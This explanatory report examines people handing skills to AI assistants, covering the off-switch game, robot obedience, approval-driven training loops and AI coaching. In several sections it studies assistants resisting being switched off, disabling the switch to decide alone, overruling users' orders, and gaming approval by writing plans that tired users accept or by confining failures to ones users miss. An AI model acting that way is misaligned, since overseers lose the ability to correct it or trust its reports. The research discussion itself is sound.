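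A modern assistant may well meet the conditions of constant use and easy access. But Margondai and colleagues point out that a sensible user doesn't accept a language model's answers automatically. So by the 1998 conditions, she is consulting the model, and it isn't part of her mind. They prefer Hernández-Orallo and Vold's term "AI extenders" for systems that extend a person's abilities but also adapt, and that bring risks of lost skill, dependence and manipulation. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) also gives thinking with generative AI a separate name, and considers whether people's creative abilities might atrophy. Clark, writing with Smart and Clowes in 2025, instead sees a convergence between the extended-mind thesis and language models that retrieve outside documents before answering.

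The condition of past endorsement matters most for divergence. Everything in Otto's notebook is there because he once accepted it. The notebook may be out of date, but it can't send him to a museum because the museum pays commission. An agent that plans his day chooses among actions he has never considered, using a task definition that somebody else built into it. This is the main objection to reasoning from pens and calculators to agents. People who give up planning also hand over many small decisions about what counts as a good plan, so they know less precisely what they have given up than people who stop doing long division.

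Defenders of letting skills go can answer that people have always delegated work to others who have their own aims. Danaher leaves his tax return to an accountant, who wants to be paid and may prefer the quick way of doing it. Clients manage this risk without learning accountancy because they can compare accountants, get a second opinion or sue. But much of this protection comes from other people who know the work, so it would weaken if accountants also let the skill go.

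A different answer is that people can test an assistant's reliability by giving it thousands of cases with known answers and comparing its error count with a person's. For many tasks this is better evidence than the user's own impression. Testing can also expose bad conduct, as it did with the model that OpenAI shelved.

But an assistant can pass a test that uses the wrong standard, as the hospital tool would have done. Assistants with different aims can also pass the same test. Suppose one travel assistant books the trip that suits the customer best, and another books the trip that pays the highest commission among those the customer would accept. If the most suitable trip also pays the most in every test case, the two assistants will get identical scores. A tester can add cases in which a less suitable trip pays more, but only if she thinks of commission as a possible aim and knows which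 trip suits the customer best. Tests of values therefore depend on someone's understanding of the task, though not necessarily the user's.

### When a person makes the result worse

A person's involvement in a decision may do harm even when she and the assistant share an aim and the assistant is reliable. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) works out when she should decide alone, use the assistant's advice, or let the assistant decide.

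In the model, a person estimates an unknown number and tries to minimize the average squared error. She starts with general knowledge of precision $\tau_0$, where precision is the inverse of variance, so a higher value means better information. Her own evidence has precision $\tau_H$ and the assistant's has precision $\tau_A$. Each body of evidence consists of separate clues, and $\lambda$ is the share of the assistant's clues that she already has. Her one mistake is to treat the assistant's estimate as independent of hers, so she counts any shared clue twice. Psychologists call this correlation neglect.

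The expected error is then

$$L_{\text{person}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_H},\qquad L_{\text{AI}}=\frac{1}{\tau_0+\tau_A},\qquad L_{\text{both}}=\frac{1}{T}+\frac{2\lambda\tau_A}{T^2},$$

with $T=\tau_0+\tau_H+\tau_A$. If the two shared no clues, working together would give an error of $1/T$. The other term is the price of overlap, which leaves the assistant with less to add and makes the person double-count.

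Suppose a valuer estimates what a house will sell for from recent sales of similar houses. She remembers ten such sales, and her general knowledge of the town is as informative as ten more. If ten sales have a precision of 1, her error without the assistant is 0.5, while someone with only the general knowledge would have an error of 1. She already knows two-thirds of the sales the assistant uses.

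| Sales the assistant uses | Valuer alone | Assistant alone | Together, with double-counting | Together, weighted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.510 | 0.491 |
| 9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 12 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.469 | 0.438 |

If she double-counts, she does best alone when the assistant uses three sales and best with its help when it uses nine. When it uses twelve, she does worse with its help than the assistant does alone. She still knows two sales that it doesn't, but the harm from her double-counting outweighs the benefit of those sales.

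As the assistant improves, the team moves down the table. The best arrangement also depends on how many of the assistant's sales the valuer already knows. If she knows fewer than half, even a weak assistant helps her. If she knows more than three-quarters, working together is never best, so she should work alone until the assistant has more sales than she does and then leave the job to it. The three-quarters limit is specific to this example because it depends on how her evidence compares with her general knowledge.

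How she combines the estimates matters most, since a valuer who weights them correctly beats the assistant alone in every row. Amin and colleagues conclude that if users don't get better at using assistants, leaving the work to the assistants will eventually give better results as they improve. They propose training users, designing interfaces that separate new information from old, and training assistants to predict what people miss. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which Margondai and colleagues cite, also suggests that simply adding a person to an AI system is a poor plan.

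The model treats the valuer's skill as fixed, which helps the case for letting skills go. Suppose she works with the nine-sale assistant for years and forgets half her sales, including half of those they share. Together they now have an error of 0.521, against 0.526 for the assistant alone, so there is almost no reason left to involve her. Handing over the work now looks right partly because she has lost skill.

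The model also assumes that the person and the assistant have the same goal. Suppose instead that the twelve-sale assistant was trained to estimate asking prices, which are higher than sale prices by 0.3 times the typical error of someone with only the general knowledge. Its error in estimating sale prices then rises by 0.09, the square of 0.3, to 0.545. The valuer's error alone is still 0.500, and the error of the two together is 0.481, so using the assistant alone is no longer best. A buyer who tested the assistant against asking prices would still measure an error of 0.455 and might well dismiss the valuer. But involving her helps only if she still remembers her ten sales and gives them some weight.

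### Work that nobody can do unaided

For some tasks, people have no skill to keep. No amount of practice would let a person calculate tomorrow's weather from thousands of instrument readings in time, or let a doctor produce the hospital tool's ranking. If people delegated only what they could also do themselves, they would have to give up modern weather forecasts.

It is easy to put too many tasks in this group. Margondai and colleagues describe a study in which a system built from several AI models reached up to 85.5% diagnostic accuracy on 304 unusually difficult published cases, while 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians were generalists who could not search for information or ask colleagues, and the researchers had ties to the system's maker. Unaided skill only requires doctors to treat most of their patients acceptably, and those who misdiagnose such difficult cases may still do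 that.

When a task is beyond people, they can't take it over completely from an assistant, but they may be able to do part of it. A forecaster without a computer can still look at the sky and the barometer and advise a small boat to stay in harbour. A hospital that loses its risk score can ask each doctor which patients worry her most. These fallbacks do less than the assistant did, but they may be good enough in an emergency. They are also easier to practise than trying to imitate the assistant.

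Detecting a divergence may not require the replaced skill either. Obermeyer and colleagues found the hospital tool's bias through statistics, without being able to do its ranking themselves. This supports Margondai and colleagues' view that people should move towards specifying tasks, checking results and overseeing systems. They admit that this shift appears in experiments but barely in data on actual jobs. Mitchell and colleagues' worry also applies here, since overseeing an agent may not teach people to oversee it well.

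Forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, but if an assistant plans the planting of a forest, people may not know for forty years whether it valued timber too highly relative to wildlife. People then lose little by letting the planning skill go, because it would not have protected them. However, this leaves them depending almost entirely on the assistant's value alignment.

### Governable dependence

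Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues consider dependence acceptable, or "governable", if people can observe it, it suits the user's role, and it preserves or develops the abilities that the role still needs. They think many functions can be delegated without harm, and they don't aim to make people as independent as possible. They worry about people who officially supervise a system while losing the practical ability to do so.

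A hospital pharmacist may rely on software that checks prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations. No one can remember every combination, so letting that part of the work go suits her role. She still has to recognise a dose that would harm a child, know when to call the doctor, and decide what to dispense if the software fails during the night. The hospital can observe her dependence by occasionally asking her to check prescriptions with the software switched off. If she starts to miss the dangerous doses, her dependence is no longer governable, even though the software works as well as before.

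The standard doesn't specify which abilities a role needs, a question Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues leave open. Most disagreement about keeping skills will be over this. A tenant who uses a translation app twice a year needs very little Portuguese, but a volunteer who checks translated letters needs a lot.

Observation is also harder when the assistant's aims differ from the user's. The pharmacist's software might be set to avoid every legal claim, and so advise against a drug that a patient in severe pain needs. If she accepts 98% of its warnings, the hospital can't tell from that figure whether the warnings are good or whether she has stopped weighing them against the patient's pain. To find out, somebody who knows enough pharmacy has to write cases in which the cautious answer is wrong and give them to her.

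## The case for an assistant that defers to its user

Some researchers want to put the safeguard in the assistant. They think it should start out unsure of its user's aims, learn them from what she says and does, and let her stop it. The user then doesn't have to be able to do the work herself, as long as she can tell a good proposal from a bad one. For example, the hospital would have less need to test its pharmacist if her software treated each warning as a guess about what she and her patient want, and learned from the warnings she rejected.

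An assistant that plans ahead has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct. A robot sent to fetch coffee, for example, can't fetch it once it has been switched off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out when that reason disappears.

### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a user and an assistant (a human and a robot in the paper). The assistant is considering one action, which has a value $U$ to the user. She can act on that value when she sees the proposal, but she couldn't have written it down in advance as a complete set of instructions. The assistant aims to get her as much value as possible, but it has only a range of guesses about $U$.

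The assistant moves first. It can act at once, which bypasses the user. It can tell her what it plans to do and wait for her answer. Or it can switch itself off, which has a value of 0. If it waits, she either stops it or lets it go ahead. Both players receive the same payoff:

| Assistant's move | If the user would stop it | If the user would let it act |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | $U$ | $U$ |
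| Wait | 0 | $U$ |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

A rational user, in the game's sense, lets the assistant act whenever $U$ is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. Waiting for her is then worth $\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]$, where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the values the assistant considers possible. Acting at once is worth $\mathbb{E}[U]$. Since

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0),$$

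waiting is worth at least as much as either acting or switching off. The user removes the bad cases and keeps the good ones. Waiting is strictly better if the assistant gives any chance both to the action being good for her and to its being bad, so even an assistant that is 99% confident gains by asking.

This works only because her decision depends on $U$. If the assistant modelled that decision as random, like lightning cutting the power, it would never have a positive reason to leave the switch alone.

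The assistant has no incentive to wait when it is certain about $U$, because it expects a rational user to do only what it would have done anyway. If the user might also make a mistake, waiting is worse than not waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that developers should build assistants that are uncertain about their own objectives.

The game assumes a good deal of value alignment from the start, because its assistant already aims at the user's good and lacks only the details of what that is. By contrast, the developer of the hospital tool had fixed its target as predicting costs. The design did not allow for the possibility that doctors cared about something else, so a doctor's refusal could not have counted as evidence that the target was wrong.

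### A user who makes mistakes

An example invented for this report shows how much the value of deferring depends on the user's judgement. A tenant's assistant has drafted a blunt letter to her landlord. Sending it is worth +10 to her if she is ready for a dispute and −10 if she needs to stay on good terms with him. The assistant puts the chances at 0.6 and 0.4, so sending the letter without asking is worth 6 − 4 = 2. Waiting for her decision is worth 6 if she judges perfectly, because she allows the letter in the first case and stops it in the second.

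But she reads Portuguese poorly, and may mistake a blunt letter for a polite one. If she judges rightly with probability $p$, whichever kind of letter it is, waiting is worth

$$0.6 \times 10p \;-\; 0.4 \times 10(1-p) \;=\; 10p - 4.$$

At $p = 0.6$ this equals 2, the same as sending the letter unasked. Below 0.6, the assistant does better by not waiting. The threshold equals the assistant's own 0.6 chance of being right because the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. In that case, the assistant gains from asking only if the user is more likely to be right than it is. An assistant that is justifiably 95% confident should ask only a user who is right more than 95% of the time.

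Suppose the tenant can also write a passable letter of her own, worth 3, after stopping the assistant. With perfect judgement, she lets the assistant send a good letter and replaces a bad one with her own, so waiting is worth 6 + 0.4 × 3 = 7.2. The assistant now has more to gain from asking her, because she can take over the task as well as stop it.

| Chance that she judges rightly | Value of waiting if she can only stop it | Value of waiting if she can take over |
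|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.8 | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| 0.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| *Best value without waiting* | *2.0 (send the letter)* | *3.0 (leave it to her)* |

The bottom row matters most for a user with poor judgement. If she can only stop the assistant and her judgement is no better than a coin toss, a well-meaning assistant should send the letter without asking her. If she can write her own, it should switch off and leave the job to her, because her letter is worth 3 and sending the assistant's is worth 2.

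This kind of deference therefore depends on the user keeping the skill that the assistant was meant to replace. If the tenant spends years approving letters and her chance of judging them correctly falls from 0.9 to 0.55, the value of waiting drops from 5 to 1.5. An assistant built on this calculation then stops asking her, even though it still aims to serve her interests as much as before.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognise the problem. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child a big red off switch. To study less extreme cases, they let the user err at random and assume that the assistant's guesses about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The gain from waiting, compared with the assistant's best alternative, is then

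$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] \;-\; |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the user lets an action of value $U$ go ahead, and $\pi'(U)$ is how quickly that probability rises as the action gets better for her. $C$ is the event that she reverses what the assistant would have chosen by itself. The first term grows with the assistant's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow her interests. The second term is the loss her reversals would cause if they were unrelated to her interests.

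A user who approves everything makes the first term zero, because her answer is the same for good and bad actions. If the assistant already favours acting, she never reverses its decision, so the second term is zero too. Waiting for her approval is then worth exactly as much as acting immediately, so any drawback to asking, even a minute of her time, makes acting without asking the better choice.

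Their standard model of human error is also more optimistic than the view of people who want to keep the skill. In the model, users err mostly when little is at stake, whereas Bainbridge expected operators to be least prepared in the rare emergencies when their decisions mattered most.

### How much doubt to build in

A developer might make the assistant less certain of what the user wants, so that it asks even a user with mediocre judgment. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this extra uncertainty strengthened the assistant's incentive to wait for the user. But it also made the assistant discount good evidence about what the user wanted, which reduced the value it produced, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from. Users got the most value when the assistant was exactly as uncertain as the evidence warranted.

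That is hard to arrange when the assistant's task definition is wrong, since it may be confident for the wrong reasons. Suppose the tenant's assistant learned from customers who were mostly ready for a dispute with their landlords. It still puts the chance that she wants a blunt letter at 0.6, but the true figure for someone in her position is 0.3. It calculates that sending the letter is worth 2 and asking a user who is right 55% of the time is worth 1.5, so it sends the letter. In fact, sending is worth −4 and asking −1.5, so asking her would have been better by 2.5, even though her judgement is barely better than chance.

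This is a reason to make the assistant ask regardless of what it calculates. Under such a rule, she loses 0.5 when the assistant's estimate is right and gains 2.5 when it is this far off, so the rule benefits her on average if the estimate is this far off more than one time in six. A perfectly calibrated assistant would already have allowed for that possibility and wouldn't need the rule. But nobody can assume such calibration in cases of divergence, where the assistant's understanding of the task is in doubt.

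Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap, which is that the assistant in their game can learn about $U$ only from the user's decision. If it had other sources, it might do best to disable the switch, learn about $U$ from those sources, and then decide without her. A modern assistant with access to a user's email and calendar has many such sources.

### When the assistant knows something the user doesn't

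Even a user who never makes an error of judgement may lack information. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) changed the off-switch game so that each player sees only part of the situation. They found that an assistant serving a perfectly rational user sometimes does best by not asking her.

In their example, a user wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that works on just one of the versions, again with equal probability, and only it knows which. The payoffs for running the code are:

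| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks before running the code, the user can't tell whether it has the older or the newer code. Her best choice is then to refuse on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The average payoff is 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs the older code without asking and asks only about the newer code, because the worst outcome with the older code is mild. When asked, she still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and the average payoff rises to 7/4.

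Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the user without loss if she knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the user more information sometimes makes it best for the assistant to defer to her less often. Better information never lowers the payoff that the two can achieve together.

Training users doesn't necessarily make assistants more deferential. A better-informed user and her assistant can do better as a team even when she makes fewer of the decisions. The proof assumes that the two share a goal and play as well as possible, so it doesn't show that she should make fewer decisions when the assistant's goal may differ from hers.

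### Obeying an imperfect person

Besides answering yes or no, a user gives orders, and some of them will be bad. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always follows orders with one that treats each order as a clue to what the person wants. The second robot estimates how much weight the person gives to different features of an outcome, then takes the action that best fits its estimate, which sometimes means disobeying.

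The ideal robot always obeys a person who always gives the best order. If she sometimes errs, a robot that always obeys is less useful to her than it could be, because it can never do better than her orders. A robot that learns her preferences correctly eventually obeys her only when her order is the best one available. The more erratic she is, the more the robot can eventually gain by disobeying, but it also takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are weaker evidence of it.

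This result is uncomfortable for someone who has lost a skill, because a robot of this kind has more reason to set aside her orders as they get worse. She may get better work but have less say over it.

All this assumes that the robot has the right model of the person. Milli and colleagues simulated two kinds of error in this model, with 10 possible actions and a person who cared about 10 features. When the model included extra, irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it should have but still did better than one that always obeyed. When the model left out features that mattered to the person, the robot obeyed too little and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

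Omissions are dangerous, as the case of the teacher who raised the mark of a clumsy essay with a real idea in it shows. Suppose her marking assistant has learned to weigh grammar, structure and vocabulary, but has no measure of originality. The essay scores badly on everything the assistant can measure, and she usually rewards those things, so her order to give it a high mark looks like a mistake. The assistant overrules her, although she has seen an originality in the essay that it can't measure.

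Milli and colleagues propose that the robot obey the person's first few orders whatever its model recommends, and use them to test whether the model would have led it to the same actions. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this improved results when the model lacked features and did no harm otherwise. The test would be harder with real users, because orders from someone who is out of practice can look much like orders from someone who cares about a feature the model lacks.

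They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that developers should make them err on the side of obedience for now. This advice suits a time when developers' models of people are poor, and it relies on users giving reasonably good orders.

### Training on approval

These models are used to work out whether an assistant with a given goal should defer. Developers can also train deference directly, by rewarding an assistant for asking at the right moments. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats the off-switch game as a special case of a multi-step model. In that model, the assistant's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about the user's aims. What the assistant learns then depends on where the rewards come from.

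The approvals used to train an agent often come from its users. Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could result. An alert user reads the agent's plan and withholds approval if it is poor. A user who is tired, or who has lost touch with the work, approves it quickly if the explanation reads well. If the developer counts both users' approvals as successes and trains on them, the agent gets better at winning tired users' approval, for example with confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim. These make problems harder for the next user to notice, so her approvals become even less reliable.

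A user's fatigue can change which plans training rewards, as an example with invented figures shows. An agent can write careful plans, which list its doubts and are sound 80% of the time, or smooth plans, which omit the doubts and are sound 60% of the time. A user who approves every sound plan and no others accepts 80% of the careful plans and 60% of the smooth ones, so training favours careful plans. A tired user who finds the doubts tedious accepts 85% of the careful plans and 95% of the smooth ones, so training favours smooth plans.

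The developer doesn't have to want this. Mitchell and colleagues point out that it can happen whenever the developer measures approval but wants correct, well-checked action, and the two diverge. Approval is then a bad target in the same way that cost was for the hospital tool. An agent might even learn which failures its users tend to miss and limit its own failures to those.

The loop also undermines the argument for deference. In the off-switch game, a user's decision is useful because it shows whether an action is good for her. Routine approvals show very little about this, but an assistant that takes them at face value becomes steadily more confident that it knows what she wants, and so loses its reason to ask her.

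Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and support it with an argument, not an experiment. They also list ways developers can interrupt it, such as planting known errors in an agent's output to see whether users catch them, which shows how reliable users' approvals are. They accept training on people's preferences as part of oversight, provided someone audits the approvals against independent measures like this one.

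### Conversations that users rated well

There is better evidence that people approve of interactions that may not serve them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude from between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The researchers looked for what they call situational disempowerment, in which a person comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that aren't really hers, or acts against her values.

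Someone's real values are rarely clear from a transcript, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. One language model removed conversations that were plainly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked from machine-written summaries of groups of conversations. In a check against human ratings, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of the human's.

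Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the assistant confirmed delusions or supplied invented information, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe cases in which users handed over moral judgements, or decisions that depended on their values, were even rarer. Moderate and severe cases together made up about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5% of those on health, but less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of all use.

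The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, a user appeared to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, and in 0.018% a user had done something that seemed to go against her own values. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following an assistant's advice don't always come back to say so.

Some users asked the assistant to write their messages to partners and relatives, sent the drafts almost unchanged, and came back for more. A few soon regretted it and said the words hadn't felt like their own. The assistant had deferred to them as the off-switch game requires, since it waited each time for the user to read the draft and choose to send it, but making that choice did not protect them.

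To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues took a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, interactions with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted someone else's value judgement, but it stayed above average when there were signs that they had adopted false beliefs.

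So users' approval seems to be a fair signal of harm only when they notice the harm, and can otherwise mislead. That fits the worry about the feedback loop, but the comparison is weakened because people who rate conversations aren't typical users, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different answer.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the next link in the loop, from approval to training. Developers often train a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, and use its scores to train the assistant. The researchers wrote 360 artificial conversations designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and let a standard preference model choose among them. Its choices didn't change the share of disempowering answers much, though the share should have risen if the loop worked as described.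 The program that classified the answers was inconsistent, so Sharma and colleagues caution that the true effect may be smaller than they measured.

None of these figures measures the loss of a skill. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill need not disempower anyone, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. They think the loss matters when a person needs the skill to see her situation accurately, sense what she values or act on it. Someone who can no longer write to her sister without a script may have lost such a skill, but someone who has forgotten how to format a spreadsheet probably hasn't.

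### Agreement and permission

According to the off-switch game, an assistant that had learned its user's values perfectly would gain nothing by asking her. She might still want it to ask. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much people's willingness to hand over a decision depends on shared values.

They recruited 121 people in the United States and Britain, who first completed a standard questionnaire about their values. Each then read eight everyday dilemmas, with replies from three assistants that the researchers had set up to suit that person's answers. One dilemma was whether to go to a close friend's birthday party or stay home and prepare a presentation. For someone who valued caring for others above personal success, the assistants replied as follows:

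| Assistant | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Matches decision and reasons | Go to the party | Being there shows care for the friend |
| Matches decision only | Go to the party | It strengthens your reputation |
| Matches reasons only | Stay home | Caring for a friend includes not overextending yourself |

When asked which assistant they would go to for advice, participants chose the one that matched only their reasons in 40% of cases, the one that matched both their reasons and their decision in 31%, and the one that matched only their decision in 29%. Many people seem to like hearing a case for the other option from someone who cares about the same things. Park and colleagues note that they measured which assistant people picked, and can't tell whether anyone was looking for a challenge or reconsidered a decision because of it.

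The participants then considered new tasks, such as replying to an apology, dividing a donation among charities or screening job applicants. For each task, they could choose one of the three assistants or none of them. They refused all three 12% of the time when the assistant would only give advice, 27% when it would draft a message for them to review, and 38% when it would act on their behalf. The 27% figure is harder to interpret because the drafting tasks differed from the others. Advising and acting involved the same six tasks, so the rise from 12% to 38% reflects the assistant's role.

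When people let an assistant act, they chose each of the three almost equally often. The assistant that matched both the decision and the reasons was not the clear favourite, as it should have been if shared values amounted to permission. The earlier preference for the assistant that matched only the reasons faded as people shifted towards the one that matched the decision too, but no assistant had a reliable lead in the new tasks.

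Park and colleagues suggest that this may be because people care about who bears responsibility and whether they can review or correct what the assistant does. Participants may also have doubted the assistants' competence, since they had seen only eight short replies from each and didn't see how it would handle the new task. The tasks were hypothetical, and a questionnaire about general values doesn't reliably predict what someone would do in a particular dilemma. The study therefore can't distinguish a wish to stay in charge from ordinary caution about an untested tool.

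The off-switch game counts only how good the outcome is for the user, so a correct action has the same value whether or not she agreed to it. Many people apparently think her agreement matters in itself, and Ghanem's argument that the people a system serves have a right to decide its purpose supports that view. A developer who takes this seriously can require the assistant to ask before it acts in someone's name, however confident it is. This protects the user's right to refuse, but to use that right well she must be able to judge what she is refusing. An assistant that only waits for her answer doesn't help her do that, unlike one trained to teach.

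## The case for an assistant that builds its user's skill

Some researchers think an AI assistant should build its user's skill as well as deliver the result she wants today, so that she gets better at judging its work and taking over from it. A driving instructor has a similar job, because he has to keep the car on the road during the lesson while preparing the pupil to drive without him.

### Alignment in both directions

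Most research on value alignment is about making AI systems fit people. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that alignment should also cover how people adapt to AI. They call this two-way view bidirectional alignment and base it on a review of more than 400 papers from machine learning, human-computer interaction and other fields.

Under the framework, developers should find out what people value, build systems that act on it, and keep those systems up to date as people and societies change. People should learn how the systems behave, think critically about their output and adjust how they work with them. "Aligning humans with AI" therefore includes helping people to criticise what a system does, rather than training them to accept it.

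A user can adapt well to an assistant and still be unable to manage without it. For example, a tenant might learn to write excellent instructions for her translation app without learning any Portuguese.

The same gap appears in a more formal proposal. Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, want developers to train an assistant on whole collaborations instead of single answers. The assistant's policy $\pi_\theta$, its rule for choosing actions, should maximise

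$$\mathbb{E}[V_1 + V_2 + \dots + V_T], \qquad V_t = V(x_t, h_t, m_t, \text{history}).$$

Here $x_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $h_t$ and $m_t$ are what the user and the assistant do, the history is everything that happened before, and $V_t$ is the value of the joint result at that step. An answer that pleases the user now can lower this total if it later leads her to rely too much on the assistant. The assistant can raise the total by admitting uncertainty, even if she likes that answer less.

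Measuring only what a user and an assistant achieve together can hide a decline in the user's own skill. Chen and colleagues call a collaboration complementary when the pair does better than either member would alone. Suppose a translator scores 6 without an app, the app scores 5 alone, and together they score 7. Some years later the translator scores 3 alone, while the other two scores are unchanged. The collaboration is still complementary, and its margin over the better member has grown from 1 to 2, because the better member is now the app. Evaluating an assistant that is supposed to build skill therefore requires a separate measure of how well its user does without it.

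### Steering a driver towards what she can learn

Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Proximal State Nudging*, add such a measure to shared control, in which a person and a machine steer together. Ordinary shared control blends the driver's commands with those of an expert controller, which might get 80% of the weight. The driver may then be unable to tell her own steering from the corrections, and may credit herself with a turn the machine made.

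The method borrows an idea from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who held that people learn most from tasks just beyond what they can do alone. For each state $s$ (the car's position, angle and speed), it estimates how much help improves the result:

$$\phi(s) \approx \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{with help}] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s,\ \text{alone}].$$

$R$ is the task reward, such as a fast lap. Srivastava and colleagues call $\phi$ the "learnability" of the state and rescale it to lie between 0 and 1. The computer then generates several short plans and gives each plan $\tau$, with $T$ states, the score

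$$J(\tau) = w_1\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_i) + w_2\,R(\tau).$$

The assistant carries out the first action of the best plan, then plans again from the new position. Where learnability is high, it also reduces its share of control from $\alpha$ to $\alpha(1-\phi)$, so that the driver can feel what her own actions do.

Suppose a driver can enter a bend in three ways. The figures below are invented. Both weights are 0.5, and the task reward is the result with help.

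| Way into the bend | Result with help | Result alone | Learnability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her usual line | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.475 |
| A wider line | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.600 |
| Far too fast | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.150 |

Ordinary assistance would keep her on the usual line, which gives the best result. This method steers her towards the wider line, where its share of control drops to 48% if it is normally 80%.

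Srivastava and colleagues first tried the method on simulated learners in Lunar Lander, a simple game about landing a spacecraft. After training, those learners landed better on their own than learners who had trained with other kinds of assistance or with none. The researchers then recruited 60 people, mostly university students, for two tasks in a driving simulator. In each task, ten people practised with the new method, ten with ordinary blended control and ten by themselves.

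Thirty people each raced two laps of a two-mile track alone, then two practice laps, then two more laps alone. Those who practised with the new method improved their lap times about five times as much as those who used blended control. Those who practised alone improved their lap times the most, by a statistically significant margin, but had more than twice as many collisions during practice. The new method did better than solo practice on smoothness and similarity to an expert's driving.

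The other thirty practised parallel parking. The paper's main figure, a gain in unaided skill up to seven times that from blended control, comes from tests in which they had to park from an angle they hadn't seen in the first trials. At the familiar angle, the effects were mostly too weak to be statistically convincing. Practice with the new method caused fewer collisions than practice alone, though blended control caused fewer still.

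These results show that an assistant can protect learners while still letting them learn, at least for an hour. Srivastava and colleagues did not test how much the drivers remembered weeks later. They also estimated learnability from earlier novices' driving and kept the estimates fixed, so the system did not track what each new driver had learned.

The learnability measure captures how much help improves a result, which can differ from how much a person learns. A state gets a low score for being too hard only if the assistant can't cope with it either, so a better expert isn't necessarily a better teacher. If a superb controller could bring the driver safely through the bend at far too high a speed, the result with help might rise to 0.90. That way into the bend would then have a learnability of 0.80, the highest of the three, and the rule would cut the controller's share to 16% where the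 driver is least able to cope. The task reward might still steer the car away from such plans.

### A coach with a different goal

In the off-switch game, the user and the assistant received the same payoff. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) give them different payoffs in *AI Coaching for Accelerating Human Skill Development with Reinforcement Learning*. In their "coaching game", the learner wants to do the task well now, with as much help as she can get, while the coach's payoff depends on how well she later does without help.

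Their example is drone racing. At each moment, the computer mixes the learner's command $a^L$ with an expert's command $a^*$:

$$a = \lambda a^* + (1-\lambda)a^L.$$

The coach chooses $\lambda$, which runs from 0 (no help) to 1 (full control), separately for each steering control. The learner's reward is $r^{\text{task}}(s,a)$, the quality of the flight that results from the mixture. The coach's reward is what Wang and colleagues call the Value of Independence:

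$$\text{VoI}(s_t,\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{alone}}[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots\,].$$

Here $r_t$ is the task reward at time $t$, and the average is over flights in which the learner gets no more help. The formula measures how well she would fly with her present skill $\theta_t$ if the coach left now. The discount factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, gives later rewards a little less weight.

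The two rewards can conflict at a single gate. If the coach takes most of the control, the learner might get through 95% of the time today but only 40% alone next week. With less help, she might get through 60% of the time today and 55% alone next week. She would choose more help, and the coach would choose less.

Working out how every learner would do alone, at every moment, takes too much computation. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the coach on simulated learners and rewarded it for each rise in their skill, $\theta_t - \theta_{t-1}$. A simulated beginner steers almost at random, while a simulated expert stays close to the best command. A learner's skill may change after a success or failure. Successes help beginners most, and failures teach more to those already fairly good. These effects are assumptions about how people learn, and the researchers varied the strength of the effects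 so that the coach would train with many kinds of learner.

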